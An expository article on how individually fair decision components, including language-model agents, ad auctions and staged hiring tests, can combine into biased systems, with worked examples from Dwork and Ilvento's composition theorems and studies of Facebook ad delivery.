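# How Individually Reasonable Agents Combine into Biased Pipelines

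## What a pipeline of agents is and how its bias is measured

A pipeline of agents is a decision-making system made of components that can each run alone but are connected so that the output of one becomes the input of another. The components may be language models, older statistical models or plain decision rules. Companies and researchers have built such pipelines to screen job applicants, score loan requests and decide which emergency patient a doctor should see first. Developers mostly check the components one at a time, but applicants and patients are subject to the decisions of the whole system, which can behave differently from its components. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can violate a fairness definition even when each of its components satisfies it.

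Emergent bias is bias in the whole system that its components, when run alone, show less strongly, not at all, or in the opposite direction. Whether a system has emergent bias depends on the definition of bias and the baseline for comparison, and published studies differ on both.

### A hiring system in three parts

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a training programme. A reader turns each résumé into a short profile of degrees, years of experience and skills. A ranker compares the profiles and puts them in order. An approver goes down the ranked list and decides whom to interview. Real systems have more parts. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, 2025) describes one with separate modules for preparing documents and video, building the candidate's profile, checking it against public data, and scoring technical and cultural fit with deductions for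 risk. A human then makes the final decision.

The reader, ranker and approver could each be a language-model agent. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. An agent is such a model with a task and some freedom in how to carry it out. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which documents a survey of 30 commercial agents at the end of 2025, requires four properties: little human oversight, goals that need planning, tools that act on the outside world, and the ability to handle loosely specified tasks. Research on pipelines uses the word more broadly, for any language model that has a role and passes its output to others.

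Engineers have ordinary reasons to build agents separately. VentureBeat's *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn's success with AI agents* describes a hiring assistant in which a supervisor agent hands work to sub-agents that are "good at one and only one job". LinkedIn's engineers tune each sub-agent for its own task, and they liken the platform to Lego blocks that a developer can recombine. A narrow task is also easier to test. For example, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes an audit that runs synthetic résumés through a ranker and computes a set of fairness measures, with no need for a downstream approver.

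Most commercial agents run one company's model inside another company's software and process a third company's data. The AI Agent Index observes that a developer often controls only some of the inputs and processes, so evaluating the model alone is not enough. The developers of 25 of the index's 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results.

Testing an agent separately also assumes that its input is accurate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, notes that reading résumés in many languages and layouts remains difficult even for models whose output is correctly formatted. A ranker that is fair when given accurate profiles may then receive profiles from which the résumé-reading agent has dropped foreign degrees, with no sign of the error in their format.

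A system's topology is the pattern of which agents read which other agents' output. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, draw it as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to any agent that reads its output. The three-part hiring system is a chain. LinkedIn's assistant is a hub, since all messages pass through the supervisor. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, also study a ring, where each agent reads its two neighbours, and a shared pool, where every agent reads all the others. Topology determines which mistakes a component can catch. An approver can repair the reader's omissions only if it sees the original résumés as well as the ranked list, but then it can also react to the names on the résumés.

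### Fairness to individuals and to groups

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. For a yes-or-no decision their definition of individual fairness comes down to one inequality, which must hold for every pair of people u and v:

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

p_u and p_v are the two people's probabilities of the favourable outcome, and D(u, v) is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. With more than two outcomes, the left side becomes half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.57 satisfy the definition, but 0.60 and 0.45 violate it.

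Individual fairness depends on D, and there is no agreed D for job applicants. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying the metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework, and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. They also proved that if a component is individually fair, any further step that uses only that component's output preserves the guarantee. A ranker that scored each profile by a fixed rule, using nothing but that profile, would therefore preserve the reader's fairness. The guarantee no longer holds once the ranker compares candidates with one another or the approver goes back to the résumé.

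Group fairness avoids the metric by comparing statistics. Suppose that half of the 200 applicants belong to group A and half to group B, that 50 of the As and 20 of the Bs are qualified, and that the system issues these invitations:

| Invited | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

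Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, Pr(invited | A) = Pr(invited | B). The rates here are 45% and 24%, so the system falls short of parity by 21 percentage points. Giving each group 30 invitations would satisfy it.

Equal opportunity requires that qualified people in both groups be invited at the same rate: Pr(invited | A, qualified) = Pr(invited | B, qualified). The system satisfies this because it invites 80% of the qualified people in each group. If it had invited only 10 of the 20 qualified Bs, their rate would have been 50%, and the system would have failed by 30 percentage points.

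Equalized odds also requires equal invitation rates for the unqualified members of each group. The system meets this requirement too, inviting 10% of them in both groups. If it had invited 16 of the 80 unqualified Bs, or 20%, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but would miss equalized odds by 10 percentage points.

So one set of decisions can be fair by two definitions and unfair by the third. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected that demographic parity allows a firm to pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They also objected that it forbids even a perfect predictor when qualification rates differ between groups. Their own definitions take the label "qualified" as given, so these definitions will not reveal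 any past discrimination that shaped the label.

A component is fair in isolation when it satisfies a stated definition of fairness while running alone on its own test population. This does not guarantee fairness in a pipeline, because a different definition may matter at the end of the pipeline and the previous component may deliver a different population.

### Changing one word and running the case again

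Language models make a more direct test possible. The tester writes two versions of a case, called a counterfactual pair, that differ only in a demographic attribute, and compares the results. If the attribute is irrelevant to the task, this test applies individual fairness without the metric problem, because the two versions are at distance zero and must therefore have equal probabilities. If an applicant has a 0.62 chance of an invitation as a man and 0.55 as a woman, the gap is 0.07. If the test covers 100 pairs and the decision changes in eight of them, the flip rate is 8%.

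*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) applied the idea to single models, using written decision problems with blanks for demographic details. Wang and colleagues apply it to whole teams of agents. They run the complete system once for each version of a patient and compare the final decisions, because no agent sees more than one version and therefore none could notice a difference.

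The test needs a control, and many studies have lacked one. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording a sentence changed 14.1%, and chance could explain the difference, so the gender-swap result does not by itself show discrimination. When they added such controls to an earlier study of clinical models, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method did find a clear gender bias in models that guess people's occupations from short biographies, so the control does not remove every effect.

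The direction of changed decisions is a better signal of discrimination than their number. Random sensitivity to wording should push decisions both ways about equally, while discrimination pushes them mostly one way. In the example of eight changed decisions, a four-four split would mean little, but all eight changing in the same direction would deserve attention. Yang and colleagues also warn that flip rates miss a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, since the answer is still yes. Missing such a fall matters more in a pipeline because the next component may use the probability, so two candidates who both passed the reader can end up in quite different places on the ranker's list.

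### Bias as a lean between options

So far bias has meant unequal treatment of people. Much of the literature on interacting agents uses the word to mean a systematic preference for one of several options that should be equivalent. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose between two equally good words and earn points when they match a partner's choice. A model that picks one of the words 70% of the time before any interaction has an individual bias in this sense, even though it has harmed nobody.

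Hiring systems have biases of this kind too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models on pairs of résumés, one stronger than the other. All four chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. Presentation order is not a protected characteristic, and an audit by race or gender on shuffled pairs would find nothing wrong. But if an upstream component sorts applicants by postcode or surname, the preference for the second résumé affects some groups more than others, and a bias that looked harmless in one component makes the pipeline treat those groups unequally.

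Some measures partly fit both senses of bias. Li and colleagues ask models to divide probability among three fictional people and treat any departure from one third each as bias. An output of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore counts as more biased than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, regardless of who is favoured or why. This measures how far the output is from an even split, but detecting bias against a particular group requires checking separately who gets the higher probabilities.

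### Compared with which component?

Connecting components can amplify, suppress, induce or reverse a bias. Amplification means that the system has a larger bias than its components, in the same direction, and suppression means that it has a smaller one. Induction means that the system is biased although its components are neutral, and reversal means that the system's bias runs opposite to that of its components. Flint and colleagues found a reversal in Meta's Llama model. On its own, the model leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more copies tended to settle on "gay".

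The definitions don't specify what "its components" means when the components have different biases. In the hiring system, for example, an auditor might test each component with neutral stand-ins for the other two. With invented numbers, the gap in invitation rates in favour of group A is 0.02 for the reader, 0.04 for the ranker and 0.12 for the approver. The pipeline with all three real components has a gap of 0.08.

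| Baseline | Value | Pipeline's gap divided by baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.02 | 4.0 | Amplification |
| Mean of the components | 0.06 | 1.3 | Amplification |
| Worst component | 0.12 | 0.67 | Suppression |
| Sum of the components | 0.18 | 0.44 | Suppression |

The system is the same in every row, but published studies use different rows. Li and colleagues divide by the bias of the first agent. Wang and colleagues compare a team's decision with the answers its members gave independently, and count a tie as amplification. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, compare a panel with each of its members, which can give different results for different members. One of their panels, which predicted incomes, had an accuracy gap of 0.099 between men and women. Its members' gaps were 0.158, 0.109 and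 0.080, so the panel was 37% less biased than its worst member and 24% more biased than its best.

Each baseline suits a different purpose. The mean suits a panel whose members all answer the same question, since it is roughly the bias one would expect from a member picked at random. The sum suits components that each add their own bias, and a system that exceeds it has some interaction between its parts. The worst component matters to anyone who certifies components, because they need to know whether the whole system stays below a limit when every part does. A system must also at least exceed its worst component, not just its average one, to show "a behaviour none of them shows alone".

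A few results exceed every baseline, including the sum of the agents' separate effects. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted instructions to favour female students in a system that predicts who will pass a course. With Google's Gemini 3, planting them in one agent at a time shifted the predictions by 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, a total of 0.188. Planting them in all three at once shifted the predictions by 0.366. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single shifts were 0.053, 0.055 and 0.076, and the joint shift was 0.090. That is about half their sum of 0.184, and it exceeds the largest single shift by less than the margin of error.

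Ratios can mislead, because a tenfold rise in bias from 0.005 to 0.05 may matter less in practice than a doubling from 0.10 to 0.20. Induction has no ratio, because its baseline is zero. In practice, though, a measured baseline is rarely exactly zero. With 100 applicants per group and selection rates near 30%, the standard error of the gap is about 6.5 percentage points, so a component with a true gap of 5 points will often appear neutral. What looks like induction may therefore be amplification of a bias that the test was too small to detect. Madigan and colleagues record the absolute value of each gap, so their measure can't show when a bias reverses direction or when opposite biases in two components cancel.

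Finally, a claim that an agent is unbiased alone has to specify what input the agent was given. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that agents appeared unbiased in isolation, meaning in their first interaction, before they had any history. The bias emerged once they had accumulated different memories of earlier encounters. One could say that no individual had the bias, or equally that each had it all along, as a disposition to respond to certain histories in a certain way, but was tested only with an empty history. On the second description, testing a single agent with other histories might have predicted what the group would do.

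## Two fair advertisers competing for one ad slot

A web page may have room for only one ad, so the platform has to choose among competing advertisers. This is Dwork and Ilvento's main example of components that are fair in isolation but unfair when combined. In their example, a jobs advertiser bids on people according to their qualifications, and a household-goods advertiser bids according to how likely they are to buy. If both bid on the same person, that person sees only the winner's ad.

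Each advertiser needs its own metric, because two people can be alike as job candidates and quite different as shoppers. The system as a whole should then satisfy one inequality for each ad i and every pair of people u and v:

|Pr(u sees ad i) − Pr(v sees ad i)| ≤ D_i(u, v)

Dwork and Ilvento call this multiple task fairness. Under this definition, a difference in shopping habits can justify showing two people different numbers of ads for goods, but not different numbers of job ads.

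### Theorem 1 and its proof

A tie-breaking rule picks the ad when both advertisers bid. The rule may be random, and it may favour different advertisers for different people. Theorem 1 shows that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any tie-breaking rule, there are individually fair bidders whose competition violates multiple task fairness. A metric is nontrivial if it places at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1.

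The proof is easiest to follow when the goods advertiser wins every tie. Let p be the probability that the goods advertiser bids on a person and p' the probability that the jobs advertiser does. If the two decide independently, the person sees the job ad only when the first stays out and the second bids, which has probability (1 − p)p'. The gap between two people is therefore

(1 − p_u)p'_u − (1 − p_v)p'_v

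If u and v are equally qualified, a fair jobs advertiser must give them the same p', so the gap becomes p'(p_v − p_u). This is zero only if the goods advertiser also treats them alike or the jobs advertiser never bids on them. But the goods advertiser may treat them differently if they differ as shoppers. Since their distance as job candidates is zero, any nonzero gap violates fairness.

Suppose the jobs advertiser bids on each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8. The goods advertiser bids on the first with probability 0.6 and on the second with probability 0.1, which is fair by its own metric if the metric places the two people at least 0.5 apart as shoppers. The job ad is shown only when the goods advertiser doesn't bid, so the first person sees it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

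The same thing can happen to people whose qualifications differ. If the jobs metric puts two people 0.1 apart, the jobs advertiser can fairly bid on them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. But if the goods advertiser bids on them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, their chances of seeing the jobs ad become 0.45 and 0.28, a gap of 0.17.

Changing the tie-breaking rule can shift the unfairness to the other ad but doesn't remove it. With a fair coin, the two equally qualified people would see the job ad with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.76. If the jobs advertiser won every tie, both would see it with probability 0.8, but two shoppers who differ only in their job qualifications could then see the goods ad at different rates.

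Theorem 1 guarantees that some fair bidders fail but gives no estimate of how often ordinary ones do. For a rough estimate, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students whom a university could invite to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same hour. They drew each student's suitability for the two events independently and fitted a fair classifier to each event. When the seminar had priority, 23% of pairs violated the pizza metric, and the worst violation in a run averaged 0.35. Flipping a coin instead lowered the worst pizza violations to about 0.17 and the share of pairs affected to 20.5%, but it also produced seminar violations in 14% of pairs, with the worst at about 0.19.

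Testing the jobs advertiser alone would not reveal any of this. But someone who knew the tie-breaking rule and each advertiser's probability of bidding on each person could calculate the result exactly, so in this case full knowledge of the components is enough to predict how the system behaves.

### Mothers who never see the job ad

A jobs advertiser whose ad reaches too few women can bid on women more often. Dwork and Ilvento explain how this can equalize the number of men and women who see the ad and still leave out a whole group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, including 40 new mothers. The goods advertiser bids only on new mothers, its most valuable customers, and always wins. The jobs advertiser first bids on everyone with probability 0.6, then raises its probability for women to 1. Its ad now reaches an average of 60 men and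 60 women, none of whom are new mothers.

| People who see the job ad | Equal bidding | More bidding on women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| New mothers | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Other women | 36 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| All women | 36 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

An audit by gender would now find parity. However, the extra bidding has reached only women without small children. New fathers see the ad as often as other men because the goods advertiser ignores them.

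The jobs advertiser may be unable to notice this. Employment data rarely include parental status, and the law may forbid employers to collect it, while a shop may be free to target parents. The advertiser's own bids don't reveal the problem either, since it bids on mothers the same way as on other women. Some fairness methods check many overlapping subgroups, but only those that can be identified in the data.

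An employer could also exploit this effect. To keep women from seeing an ad for a technical job, it could aggressively advertise a single opening in team management, for which many women qualify. The management ad would crowd out the technical one. Dwork and Ilvento compare this to the illegal practice of steering minorities towards worse credit cards.

### An ad for science careers in 191 countries

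Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a pattern of this kind on Facebook. They ran an ad in 191 countries offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and targeted it at both men and women aged 18 and over. Men saw it about 2.53 million times, 28% more than the 1.98 million times women saw it. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw the ad 45% more often.

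Lambrecht and Tucker found that women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw and men on 0.131%, so a lack of interest among women doesn't seem to explain the gap in who saw the ads. Neither does a shortage of women on the platform, since they made up 54% of its users in the United States. The gap also didn't vary significantly with women's education or employment in each country, although the World Bank figures for this comparison were missing for more than half of the countries.

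The remaining explanation was price. In a separate set of data, Lambrecht and Tucker found that advertisers paid more to reach women than men, especially at the ages where the gap in views was largest. This may be because women who click on an ad are more likely than men to buy something, as they were in one online retailer's records. A platform that looks for the cheapest views will therefore show a careers ad mostly to men, even if no one intends it.

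Men also saw the ad more often on three other platforms. According to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021), the Google campaign produced about 38,000 views by men, at 19 cents each, and 29,000 by women, at 20 cents each. A one-cent price difference can accompany a 31% gap in views because the winner of an auction gets the whole slot, so a slightly higher price can mean many more lost auctions.

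Lambrecht and Tucker then tried the obvious correction, running a separate campaign for each gender. Facebook rejected it because aiming a job ad at one gender breaks US federal law.

Their case for price is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out alternatives and did not vary the price themselves. The click rates show that an accurate prediction of interest would have favoured women, but they don't show what Facebook's software actually predicted.

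### Auction or relevance prediction?

The distinction matters because Facebook combined each bid with an estimate of how likely people were to respond and how relevant the ad was to the user, rather than selling the slot to the highest bidder. The relevance predictor is a third component, and it may have a bias of its own.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the two causes by buying more than $8,500 worth of Facebook ads. To isolate the market's effect, they ran the same ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. Since only the budget changed, the difference came from what the advertiser could afford, as Lambrecht and Tucker had suggested.

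They then kept the budget the same and changed the content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female. The picture had the largest effect. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

Ali and colleagues ran ads with stereotypically male and female images made 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the file still contained the image. Among all US users, the invisible male images reached an audience of roughly 60% men, and the invisible female images reached one of roughly 45% men. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so software must have classified the images and steered the ads accordingly.

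The effect extended to job ads. Ali and colleagues targeted ads for 11 kinds of job at the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. The people who saw the lumber ads were over 90% male and over 70% white, while those who saw the janitor ads were over 65% female and over 75% Black. Facebook does not report race, so the team built the target audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. The audiences for different housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black.

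Competition alone can't explain the differences between these job ads, since they all competed with the same advertisers for the same people. It can still explain part of why any one ad's audience wasn't evenly split between men and women. Both causes are real, but competition had the smaller effect. Changing the budget moved the share of men by somewhat more than 10 percentage points, while changing the job moved it from about 15% for supermarket cashiers to 90% for lumber workers. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, men received 56% of the views. Price alone could produce a skew of that size, but so could a modest error in predicted relevance.

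Anyone testing components needs to approach the two causes differently. The auction's effect is emergent bias in the strict sense, because it requires no unfair component. The relevance predictor already treats groups differently before any advertisers compete. A platform could have found this by running the predictor alone on pairs of users, but outsiders had to infer it from finished campaigns.

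### Later evidence and the settlement with Meta

In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran 101 simultaneous campaigns on a social media platform, one for each high school. Girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average, although girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click when they saw the ad. This resembles Lambrecht and Tucker's result, and either cause could explain it too.

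In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that its software for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. The two sides settled within a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act then allowed, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. This system compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who see it, and is meant to narrow the difference.

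The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* lists the targets Meta had to meet by the end of 2023 for the vast majority of housing ads. Meta had to reduce the difference by sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of those ads, and the difference by estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less in 81.0%. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results and had issued five reports by the end of 2024. The agreement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. In January 2023, Meta also announced that it would eventually extend the system to job and credit ads, according to Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023).

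These targets apply to the output of the whole system, so they work whether the auction or the predictor caused the skew. Like any group measure, though, they catch skew only between the groups they measure. The government's complaint also alleged discrimination by familial status, but the published targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. A landlord's ad could meet both targets and still fail to reach most mothers if other advertisers outbid the landlord for them.

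### Choosing the advertiser before anyone bids

Dwork and Ilvento's fix, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition. The platform first picks an advertiser at random, using the same odds for every person. Only that advertiser then decides whether to show its ad, and if it declines, the slot stays empty.

Let q be the chance of drawing the jobs advertiser. A person now sees the job ad with probability q × p', and the goods advertiser's preferences have dropped out of the formula. The gap between two people is q|p'_u − p'_v|. A fair jobs advertiser keeps |p'_u − p'_v| within the allowed distance, and multiplying by q can only make it smaller. With equal odds, the two equally qualified people from the earlier example fare as follows:

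| Probability of seeing | Goods advertiser wins ties | Random draw first |
|---|---|---|
| Job ad | 0.32 and 0.72 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Goods ad | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.30 and 0.05 |
| Either ad | 0.92 and 0.82 | 0.70 and 0.45 |

The draw also helps the new mothers, without anyone having to identify them. If the jobs advertiser bids on each person with probability 0.6, then 30% of mothers, 30% of other women and 30% of men see its ad. The platform can run the draw by itself, and the advertisers don't need to share data or retrain anything.

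This remedy leaves some slots empty. In the table, the expected number of ads shown to the two people falls by about a third, from 1.74 to 1.15. In the pizza and seminar simulation, each event lost about 50% of the value it would have had with no rival. Raising every invitation probability by 10% reduced the loss to about 40%. A commercial platform would also have to turn away the higher bidder about half the time, so voluntary adoption is hard to imagine for ordinary ads.

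Dwork and Ilvento also describe a repair that keeps the auction but changes how the losing bidder bids. In the example, the jobs advertiser could lower its bidding probability for the second person from 0.8 to about 0.36, so that both people would see the job ad with probability 0.32. Choosing that probability requires knowing the rival's bids. An auditor who tested the jobs advertiser alone would find that it bids for equally qualified people with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.36, and would probably fail it, even though this difference makes the system fair.

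Drawing the advertiser first preserves the fairness of components that are already fair, but it can't fix a biased component. If a relevance predictor still decided who should see the lumber ad, a draw with equal odds would halve the number of people who saw it, but there would still be nine men for every woman among them. Ali and colleagues therefore include a more drastic option among their possible remedies, which is for the platform to switch off optimization for some ads and show them to a random sample of the advertiser's audience.

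## Hiring and promotion in stages

When an employer hires in stages, only the people who pass one stage reach the next. Unlike the two advertisers, the stages have a common goal, but the whole process may still be unfair even if each stage is fair. Two simple tests are enough to show this.

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that the employer hires everyone who passes both a written test and an interview. An auditor gives all 200 applicants both the test and the interview, and finds that exactly 50 people in each group pass each one. Both stages satisfy demographic parity. But in group A the same 50 people pass both, while in group B passing one is independent of passing the other.

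| Applicants who pass | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 50 | 25 |
| Only the written test | 0 | 25 |
| Only the interview | 0 | 25 |
| Neither | 50 | 25 |

The employer hires 50 As and 25 Bs.

Let p and q be a group's pass rates on the two tests, and j the share of the group that passes both. Everyone who passes both is among those who pass each one, so j can't exceed the smaller of p and q. The share that passes at least one test is p + q − j, where subtracting j avoids counting the same people twice. This share can't exceed 1, so j must be at least p + q − 1. It can't be negative either, which gives

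max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q)

When both pass rates are 0.5, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the employer could hire half of one group and nobody from the other. The possible gap is smaller when the tests are easier. With pass rates of 0.9, the joint rate lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so two groups can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But the possible gap grows with the number of tests, and after ten tests with pass rates of 0.9, the final rate can be anything from 0 to 0.9.

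The separate pass rates therefore don't determine the final rate, which also depends on how often people who pass one test pass the other. That may differ between groups. The auditor could have found this difference by giving the interview only to people who had passed the written test. All 50 As would have passed, but only 25 of the 50 Bs.

### Balanced shortlists at eight technology firms

Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, estimated how much real stages overlap, using about 799,000 applications to eight US technology firms. They trained one model to predict which applicants a recruiter would advance and another to predict which of those a hiring manager would then advance. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43, between group A's complete overlap and group B's independence. It was 0.49 for finance jobs and 0.35 for legal and public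 relations jobs, perhaps because a résumé shows technical skills more clearly than social skills.

They then simulated a popular diversity policy, a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women. The simulated manager was not biased and applied the same cut-off to everyone. In jobs that attracted fewer women than men, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and only 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, women made up 36% of the finalists.

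The loss comes from the overlap between the screener's criteria and the manager's. To fill half the shortlist from a smaller pool of women, the screener has to accept women with lower screening scores. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to those scores, half of the people hired will still be women. If the manager uses exactly the same criteria as the screener, the manager turns down the women whom the lower cut-off let in, and the policy achieves nothing. Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore recommend a screener that favours good candidates whom the manager would tend to overlook. A screener trained to imitate the manager is the worst choice for this purpose.

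In the worked example, the two tests agreed more closely for one group than for the other. Parasurama and Ipeirotis found almost no such difference between men and women on average (−0.007), but in individual job postings the difference ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. Some of this variation may be noise. Their model of the managers' decisions was also much less accurate than their model of the recruiters', so the overlap between the stages is uncertain.

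### When one acceptance is enough

A student who applies to several colleges needs only one place. Dwork and Ilvento argue that fairness in such cases should concern the chance of at least one acceptance, and they call this OR fairness. The joint pass rate in the previous example is the corresponding AND measure. The overlap that helped group A when applicants needed both passes hurts it when they need only one. In the table above, 75 Bs but only 50 As pass at least one test.

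Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which every member of one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while half the members of another group have a 0.5 chance and the other half are certain of acceptance. Both groups average 0.75. After two independent applications, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 0.9375 in the uniform group and 0.875 in the mixed one. The second application does not help people who were certain to succeed with the first.

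For any group with an average chance m, the average chance after two applications is 1 − (1 − m)² minus the variance of the chances within the group. The variance is zero in the uniform group and 0.0625 in the mixed one, which accounts for the entire gap between them. To predict this gap, an auditor would have needed to record the spread of chances within each group as well as the average.

It is debatable whether anyone has been wronged here. The largest difference between two people has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, which is an improvement by the standard of individual fairness. Dwork and Ilvento treat the failure of group fairness in this case as a technicality.

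Individual fairness can fail too. Suppose that two students are 0.1 apart and that every college accepts one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2. If both apply to five colleges, their chances of getting at least one place are 0.41 and 0.67, a gap of 0.26. With 30 applications each, the gap would shrink to 0.04, but few students apply to 30 colleges.

Dwork and Ilvento also give a condition under which OR composition is safe. Suppose a set of colleges is OR-fair and gives everyone at least a 1/2 chance of a place. Adding another fair college keeps the system fair if that college also accepts everyone with probability at least 1/2. This works because a student's chance of getting no place is the product of two rejection probabilities, each at most 1/2. If two students are a distance D apart, the difference in each factor changes the product by at most D/2, so their chances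 of getting no place differ by at most D.

The same argument shows that two independent fair tests are safe to use in sequence if nobody has more than a 1/2 chance of passing either. Combining fair decisions is therefore risky when applicants need only one acceptance and the colleges are selective (OR), or when candidates must pass every test and the tests are easy (AND).

### Fair teams with unfair promotions

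In these examples, an applicant's result did not depend on who else was applying, but many later stages compare people with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies "cohort pipelines", in which each stage includes only the people who remain, and their results may depend on how they compare with the rest of the group. Its main example is a company that hires a team and later promotes the team's best member.

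They assume both stages are fair in isolation. Similar people have similar chances of joining the team, and within any one team, similar people have similar chances of promotion. But neither condition requires similar people in different teams to have similar chances of promotion.

This gap allows any degree of unfairness. Suppose a company divides 50 candidates into ten fixed teams of five and hires one team at random. Everyone has a 10% chance, so the selection is fair. The company then promotes everyone it hired if they are the first team, and no one otherwise. Teammates always get the same result, so the promotion rule is fair within every team. Yet a candidate on the first team is certain of promotion if hired, while an equally qualified candidate on another team has no chance.

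A less contrived rule has a milder version of the problem. Dwork and colleagues calculated promotion chances in two teams under a rule that promotes one person per team on average and favours the most qualified members as far as fairness within the team allows.

| Team 1 | Qualification | Promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
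| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice has to compete with Eve. George is less qualified than Bob but has a better chance of promotion.

A company that wanted to hold back a minority could therefore do so through its choice of teammates. Suppose that four minority candidates have qualifications of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and so do four majority candidates. The company pairs each of the three weaker minority candidates with the majority candidate who is 0.1 better, and the best minority candidate with the weakest majority candidate. It then hires one pair at random and promotes the better of the two. Everyone has the same chance of being hired, and each pair contains one person from each group, so comparing the quality of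 the teams that the two groups join would not reveal the bias. But in three of the four pairs, the majority candidate gets the promotion.

Always promoting the better person is not fair within the team, since two people only 0.1 apart get chances of 100% and 0%. A fair rule could give the better person a 55% chance and the other 45%. This reduces the harm, but a minority candidate at 0.7 still has a 45% chance while a majority candidate at 0.7 has 55%. If the rule gives the minority candidate in the fourth pair 65% and the majority candidate 35%, both groups average 50%, and an audit by group would miss the remaining disparity.

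The company may also mean well. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who has trouble keeping minority staff and so places the most talented of them on the same team for mutual support, where they end up competing with one another for promotions and for shares of a fixed bonus pool. Making each of them the only star on a team avoids this. But if the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance, they now earn less than equally talented colleagues on stronger teams. Whether a way of forming teams is fair therefore depends on how the company later rewards its employees.

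### Fair before hiring or fair after it

Whether a cohort pipeline counts as fair also depends on when one measures. Suppose Alice and Bob are 0.05 apart and each has a 10% chance of being hired, always onto different teams. If hired, Alice has an 80% chance of promotion and Bob has a 30% chance. Before anyone is hired, their chances of being hired and then promoted are 8% and 3%, and the gap of 0.05 is just within the limit. Once both have job offers, the gap is 0.50, which exceeds the limit.

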